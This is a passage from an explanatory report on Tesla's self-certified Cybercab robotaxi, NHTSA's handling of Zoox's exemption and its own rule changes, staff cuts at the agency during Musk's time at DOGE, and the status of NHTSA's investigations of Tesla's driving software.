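Some of NHTSA's past statements help Tesla. In an earlier notice, NHTSA reaffirmed that its test procedures govern its own compliance testing, and that manufacturers need not design cars so that the agency can run those tests. Tesla could therefore certify a car even if a test calls for someone to press a pedal. But this concerns how NHTSA measures performance, and the foot control is a separate requirement.

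In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox made another argument in defense of its own certification. NHTSA had previously recognized that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were not required, which Zoox said could be seen as creating ambiguity about the rest. Zoox suggested that NHTSA resolve the question by reinterpreting the standards, but according to the same letter, NHTSA's position was that Zoox needed an exemption.

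Zoox certified its robotaxi in 2022 using much the same argument that NHTSA expects Tesla to make. In 2024, three NHTSA employees inspected the vehicle at Zoox's Las Vegas facility, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. They documented apparent violations of eight standards, citing the absence of brake pedals, mirrors and wipers, among other things. Zoox still maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith, but it applied for an exemption in June 2025. NHTSA granted the exemption that August and closed the investigation, so no court ruled on whether Zoox had been right.

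That history makes it harder for Tesla to say it was unaware of the problem. The law forbids a company to certify a car if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know the certificate is materially false or misleading. A company that relies on a plausible reading of an unclear rule might comply with that law even if its reading is wrong. But NHTSA had told Zoox, a direct competitor, that missing pedals and mirrors appeared to violate the standards. Tesla would need a reason to think the agency was mistaken or that the Cybercab differed from Zoox's car in a relevant way.

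Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes Rob Grant, a former executive at several self-driving companies, who thought the Zoox decision helped Tesla. NHTSA had made clear that exemptions depend on how the vehicle performs, such as whether it stops as quickly as a car with a pedal, rather than on the overall safety of the driving software. Grant thought this would keep doubts about Tesla's camera-only system out of the certification question. He is probably right, but Tesla's difficulty with the brake standard is unrelated to cameras. The same decision exempted Zoox from parts of that standard, which would have been unnecessary if those parts did not apply to driverless cars.

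NHTSA is working on eight rule changes, including changes to the rules on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. When it announced the Tesla investigation, it said that until it finishes them, "existing standards remain in force." The brake proposal would remove the requirement for manual controls from driverless cars, which makes most sense if the requirement applies to them now. Tesla could reply that an agency sometimes amends a rule merely to clarify it. On the public evidence, NHTSA has the better argument, at least on brakes, though Tesla's secret file may contain a stronger answer.

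### The case against removing the controls

Safety advocates mainly object that NHTSA has no standard for how well the software must drive, yet is already removing equipment that let a human intervene. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* explains that the brake proposal would ensure that a car can physically stop when commanded. The proposal would not test whether the software gives that command when a child steps into the road.

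NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says the agency is "tearing down pointless barriers to innovative designs" while strengthening the requirements that matter and holding developers accountable. Under the proposal, cars with manual controls would still have to meet all current rules. NHTSA is developing separate requirements for how automated cars perform in traffic. Meanwhile, it can investigate defects and oversee recalls.

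Morrison is right that a brake pedal is of little use in a taxi that nobody is supposed to drive. Relying on recalls is less reassuring, because NHTSA usually learns of a software defect only after the cars have started making mistakes on public roads. The agency hopes to finish removing the equipment requirements within months, but the project meant to speed up the first performance standards will take three years.

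Police officers and firefighters have a more immediate concern, since they may need to move a car that has stopped in their way. When NHTSA let Zoox run its demonstration, it required that staff be available to go to any car and have a way to take control of it. Zoox argued that it would keep direct control of the fleet and could quickly fix any problem. A company with a few hundred taxis in a handful of cities can promise that, but it would be much harder to promise for privately owned cars.

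Making exemptions available for cars that already exist gives companies less reason to wait for permission, and NHTSA will find it harder to refuse once hundreds of cars are carrying passengers. The agency says the change gives innovators better access to exemptions, and it can still refuse a request. Just Auto reports that Zoox, which has its exemption, now wants the standards themselves changed so that the whole industry can deploy such vehicles.

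### What happens if Tesla wins, loses or waits

If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, the company can build as many Cybercabs as it likes. Zoox and other developers could then make the same argument to avoid the cap on exempted vehicles, and Zoox would have little reason to keep accepting the conditions of its exemption. Much of the agency's work on rewriting equipment rules would also have been unnecessary.

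If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab violates a standard, it can order a recall. Tesla could hardly fix the car by adding pedals and mirrors without giving up the design. It could challenge the finding in court or, more likely, ask for an exemption. The interim rule of July 2026 would allow NHTSA to include cars already built in that exemption, but Tesla would then be subject to the cap it had tried to avoid.

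NHTSA may also change the standards before it reaches a decision. Cybercabs built under the new rules could then comply without pedals or mirrors, and the agency has said that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary. Cars built earlier would still have to meet the old standards, so Tesla could face penalties or need an exemption for them. Tesla would also need changes to more than the brake rule. At the end of July, NHTSA had announced that it intended to revise the standards on mirrors and lighting but had not yet proposed the changes.

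Axios described Tesla's strategy as a game of chicken with its regulator. Moravy, the Tesla executive who testified to the Senate, told investors that the company had "a great relationship" with Morrison and had been open with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years. NHTSA investigated Zoox even though, as Zoox (2022) pointed out in its answer to a similar order, the company had told the agency of its plans months earlier.

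But Zoox did gain time, because nearly three years passed between the order it received in September 2022 and the exemption that ended the investigation. NHTSA hopes to finish its new rules in the coming months. If it does, and it takes as long to investigate Tesla, most of the Cybercabs built during the investigation could be legal, whether or not the first thousand were.

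## Did Musk's government role weaken the agency that regulates Tesla?

NHTSA lost about a quarter of its staff between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, in cuts that began while Musk led DOGE. No public evidence shows that Musk chose which employees would go, and the agency has continued to investigate Tesla. In July 2026, it was still gathering information for its most advanced investigation of Full Self-Driving.

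Musk, who had spent more than $270 million supporting Trump's campaign, remained Tesla's chief executive throughout his time in government. Land Line, a trucking magazine, describes him as DOGE's de facto leader until the end of May 2025, though the White House claimed that he did not officially lead it, according to Quartz. He was formally a "special government employee", a category for temporary staff who may serve up to 130 days a year and keep their outside jobs. In February 2025, NHTSA had six pending investigations of Tesla's self-driving technology, according to the Associated Press (Kindy and Slodysko, 2025, *Here are all the ways Tesla could benefit*).

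### What the conflict-of-interest law forbids

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for government employees, including special government employees, to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they, or a company they serve as an officer, have a financial interest. Musk was Tesla's chief executive and largest shareholder, so he could not lawfully have helped decide whether NHTSA should drop an investigation of Tesla. His title at DOGE makes no difference, because the law depends on what an employee does.

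A "particular matter" is one that focuses on specific parties or on an identifiable group, such as a single industry. An investigation of Tesla clearly qualifies, but a policy of dismissing recent hires across the government probably does not. Dismissing three specialists in self-driving cars is a harder case, and a prosecutor would have to show that Musk took part and that the effect on Tesla was direct and predictable.

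The official who appoints an employee can waive the prohibition if the employee fully discloses the financial interest and the official finds in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. Federal rules exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in a listed company. Musk's Tesla shares were worth roughly $100 billion, which would have made a finding that they were too small very hard to defend. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked in February 2025 whether Musk had received a waiver. The White House had not published one by the time Musk left.

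A transition spokesman said in January 2025 that DOGE and its participants would comply with conflict-of-interest rules. In February, Trump and Musk pledged in a joint interview that Musk would stay out of decisions that conflicted with his business interests, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. Musk argued that DOGE's actions were "fully public" and that people would speak up if they saw a conflict. But outsiders could see only that NHTSA had lost staff, not who had drawn up the list of cuts or whether anyone had consulted Musk.

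In April 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate's investigations subcommittee estimated that Musk and his companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability to federal agencies when Trump took office. The estimate indicates how much Musk stood to gain from lenient regulators, but it isn't evidence that he asked for leniency. Only the Justice Department can enforce section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law. Peter Zeidenberg, a former prosecutor in the department's public integrity section, told the AP that it "is not going to be prosecuting Elon Musk", though he was talking about investigations already under way.

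### How many people left

NHTSA dismissed about 32 of its roughly 800 employees, or 4 percent, in February 2025 (Shepardson, 2025, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*). The Washington Post put the loss at about 10 percent, or 70 to 80 people, because it also counted employees who took buyouts. The departures included three of the roughly seven people in a new office overseeing the safety of automated vehicles.

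NHTSA then faced much larger losses. *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (Shepardson, 2025) reported in July that the agency had 772 employees on 31 May 2025 and was shrinking to 555 through a program of early departures. These 217 departures probably include many of the buyouts in the Post's count, since the government let people who resigned early stay on the payroll for months. Adding the published figures together would count some people twice.

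Budget documents measure staff in full-time equivalents, so an employee who leaves halfway through a year counts as half. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists 782 for fiscal 2025, 590 for fiscal 2026 and a proposed 544 for fiscal 2027. The drop from 2025 to 2026 is 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026) lists 762 for 2025, which would make the drop 23 percent. Part of the further reduction planned for 2027 comes from moving support work, such as information technology, to the secretary's office.

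NHTSA defended the February cuts as "modest". It said that it had kept the positions critical to its mission, had grown by 30 percent under President Joe Biden, and was "still considerably larger today than it was four years ago". The last claim was true then but no longer is, because a staff of 590 is smaller than the 646 of fiscal 2022 and close to the roughly 600 when Biden took office. Duffy said in July 2025 that his department had not cut any safety-critical employees. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of nearly half the automation office, unless the department does not consider assessing self-driving cars critical to safety.

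### Was NHTSA singled out?

Musk had a motive to weaken NHTSA. *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025) noted that he had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Bloomberg that politics should not threaten public safety, particularly when "clear conflicts of interest are in play" (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). One of the dismissed engineers told the Post that the cuts would reduce the government's ability to "understand the safety case behind Tesla's vehicles", and that the number of federal employees who could do this, already very small, was now "almost nonexistent". Cuts at the Food and Drug Administration also included staff who reviewed Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company.

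The less sinister explanation is that DOGE was dismissing probationary employees across the government. These employees, in their first year or two in a federal job, have few protections and are the easiest to dismiss. NHTSA had created the automation office during a recent expansion, and several of the office's staff were new to the government. Dismissing recent hires would have hit that office hard even if nobody at DOGE knew what it did.

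Staff losses elsewhere in the Department of Transportation support this explanation. From fiscal 2025 to 2026, the Federal Highway Administration lost 24 percent of its staff and the Federal Transit Administration lost 20 percent. Neither agency regulates Tesla's cars, yet their losses were similar to NHTSA's 23 percent. This makes it unlikely that NHTSA as a whole was singled out, although somebody could still have selected particular people within it.

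There is little evidence about Musk's own role. The AP attributed the job cuts to DOGE, but CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers, wrote that it remained unclear how directly Musk was involved in decisions affecting NHTSA. His pre-election offer to help create a federal approval process shows an interest in the agency's work, but not that he chose whom to dismiss or intervened in a Tesla case. Still, Musk was the public face of a campaign that cut jobs at the agency that regulates Tesla, and he could benefit from it even if he gave no instructions about NHTSA.

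Musk could also lose from the staff cuts at NHTSA. A dismissed employee warned that they would slow approvals of robotaxis, including Tesla's, and Tesla wanted national rules that the agency's staff would have to write. But a staff shortage hurts a company that applies for permission, as Zoox did, more than one that certifies its own cars, as Tesla did with the Cybercab. As it turned out, NHTSA decided Zoox's application in about ten months and opened its Cybercab audit on the day the service began.

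### What happened to the Tesla investigations

Some critics expected NHTSA to abandon its Tesla cases. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, told the AP in February 2025, "They will all be gone." Daniel Ives, a Wall Street analyst who follows Tesla, predicted the "defanging" of the company's regulators. These predictions were plausible because an agency's leaders can close an investigation overnight, and opponents would have little basis for a legal challenge. During Trump's first term, investigations of vehicle defects had fallen to "near all-time lows", according to CBT News. In March 2025, seven families of people killed in crashes involving Tesla's driving software wrote to Duffy to urge a full investigation. NHTSA said the layoffs would not affect its Tesla cases.

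The prediction that every case would disappear was wrong.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Incidents | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking | February 2022 | 695,000 | About 25,900, no collisions | Closed June 2026, no action by Tesla required |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | Nine crashes, one death | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
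| Remote parking feature, Actually Smart Summon | January 2025 | 2.6 million | 159, including 97 crashes, no injuries | Closed April 2026 after six software updates |
| Full Self-Driving and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.9 million | 58 at opening, including 14 crashes, 23 people injured | Preliminary evaluation, still open in March 2026 |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | 1,000 | Four, no crashes | Petition awaiting a decision |

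On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened PE25012, a preliminary evaluation of Teslas that broke traffic law with Full Self-Driving engaged. Senator Richard Blumenthal and others had called for an investigation that September, citing a rise in near-collisions, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. NHTSA's opening record, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), describes cars running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped fully, then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem there.

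Because drivers using this Level 2 system remain responsible for obeying the law, NHTSA is asking whether the software acts so abruptly that even an attentive driver has no time to stop it. The agency is also examining whether the car warns the driver of what it is about to do, and how it behaves at railroad crossings.

By 3 December 2025, owners' complaints had grown from 44 to 62. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla to report how many miles its cars had driven with the software on, and to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The answers would supply two of the figures missing from Moravy's safety case to the Senate. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall for any software change that addressed the problem and, if not, why not. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still running.

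NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust under Biden, with four crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). By then the agency had identified nine crashes and was reviewing six more incidents.

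Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, so the software has to recognize when the cameras can't see well and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software alerted the driver only immediately before impact, or not at all. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on a fatal November 2023 crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. The company also described limits in its internal data that NHTSA believes could have led Tesla to under-report such crashes.

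NHTSA has pursued this case firmly. When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) said it would examine which cars had received the update and how well the update worked. On 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla further demands in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

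Neither of the closed investigations looks like an obvious favor to Tesla. The "phantom braking" investigation concerned cars that slowed suddenly on highways with nothing ahead. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records typical slowdowns of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026. Investigators identified no collisions in more than four years.

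The Smart Summon case involved low-speed collisions in parking lots, mostly with gates, posts and parked cars. According to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), a fraction of 1 percent of sessions led to an incident. Tesla improved the detection of blocked cameras and moving gates. In both cases, NHTSA noted that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect.

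Brooks had made a more careful prediction than Cummings, telling the AP that some investigations might continue but that recalls would become less likely. Both closed cases ended without a recall, which fits his prediction, but the low risk of injury also explains the outcome. The investigations of Full Self-Driving will test his prediction better because they involve crashes that have injured people and killed one person.

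The newest case is the weakest evidence of NHTSA's own resolve, because the agency did not initiate it. Anyone may petition NHTSA to investigate a defect, and on 23 September 2026 it received petition DP26010, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones and links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. By law it should decide within 120 days of the filing, or around 21 January 2027. Granting the petition would start an investigation, not order a recall. Unlike the cases about customers' cars, this one concerns software operating without a driver who could correct it.

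Not every serious Tesla crash will turn out to be the software's fault. NHTSA is also investigating a fatal crash in Texas in which the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026). The finding came from the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls.

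### Did Musk's departure change anything?

NHTSA's scrutiny of Tesla did not depend on Musk being out of favor with Trump. On 8 May 2025, while Musk was still at DOGE, the agency wrote to Tesla to ask how its planned robotaxis would cope with poor visibility. Musk fell out publicly with Trump in June, days after leaving DOGE, and Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. NHTSA opened the traffic-violation case four months later, so that case alone is not evidence of how the agency would have acted while Musk was in office. By November, relations had recovered enough for Musk to attend a White House dinner. NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation in March 2026 and opened the Cybercab audit that September.

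### Can a smaller agency finish these cases?

Opening an investigation takes far less work than completing one. Investigators can open a preliminary evaluation based on complaints, crash reports and a few videos. To force a recall that a manufacturer resists, they must show that a defect exists and poses an unreasonable risk. NHTSA must give the company a chance to respond at a public meeting before ordering the recall, and may have to defend the order in court. Tesla's recalls have so far been voluntary, but the threat of that process is one reason manufacturers agree to them. A manufacturer has less reason to agree if it doubts that the agency has enough staff to finish the case.

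In its July 2026 request, NHTSA asked the company for monthly mileage in each driving mode, logs and video from every relevant crash, and an account of how Tesla's sensors have worked since 2020. NHTSA's engineers have to understand this material and spot what is missing. The dismissed automation specialists had skills of this kind, but they worked in a different part of the agency from the Office of Defects Investigation, which runs these cases.

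NHTSA's staffing totals don't show how many defect investigators left. Its regular budget line for enforcement fell from $19.3 million in fiscal 2025 to $15.7 million in fiscal 2026. But the 2026 budget also moved $129 million from infrastructure programs into the wider account that pays for enforcement, so investigators did not necessarily have less to spend. An undated NHTSA organizational chart, in use under Morrison, lists the deputy administrator and the assistant chief counsel for vehicle safety standards as vacant posts, and the equivalent counsel post for enforcement as filled.

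NHTSA was slow before the staff cuts, so delays since then are poor evidence that the cuts did damage. In the phantom-braking case, it sent Tesla one request for information in May 2022 and the next in July 2024, a gap of 26 months during which the agency's workforce was growing. The preliminary evaluation of poor visibility took 17 months, most of them under Trump. With so few comparable cases, nobody can say how much of that time a larger staff would have saved.

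Even a recall can leave the agency with more work. In 2023 Tesla recalled Autopilot because its controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it, and NHTSA then opened a query into whether Tesla's software update was an adequate remedy. Investigators told Tesla in 2024 that crashes were continuing and that they could see no difference in the warnings drivers received before and after the update.

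NHTSA's findings also matter to people who sue. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit her beside a Florida road. Her family's lawyer told a judge that they might well have dropped their case against Tesla if NHTSA had not found a defect.
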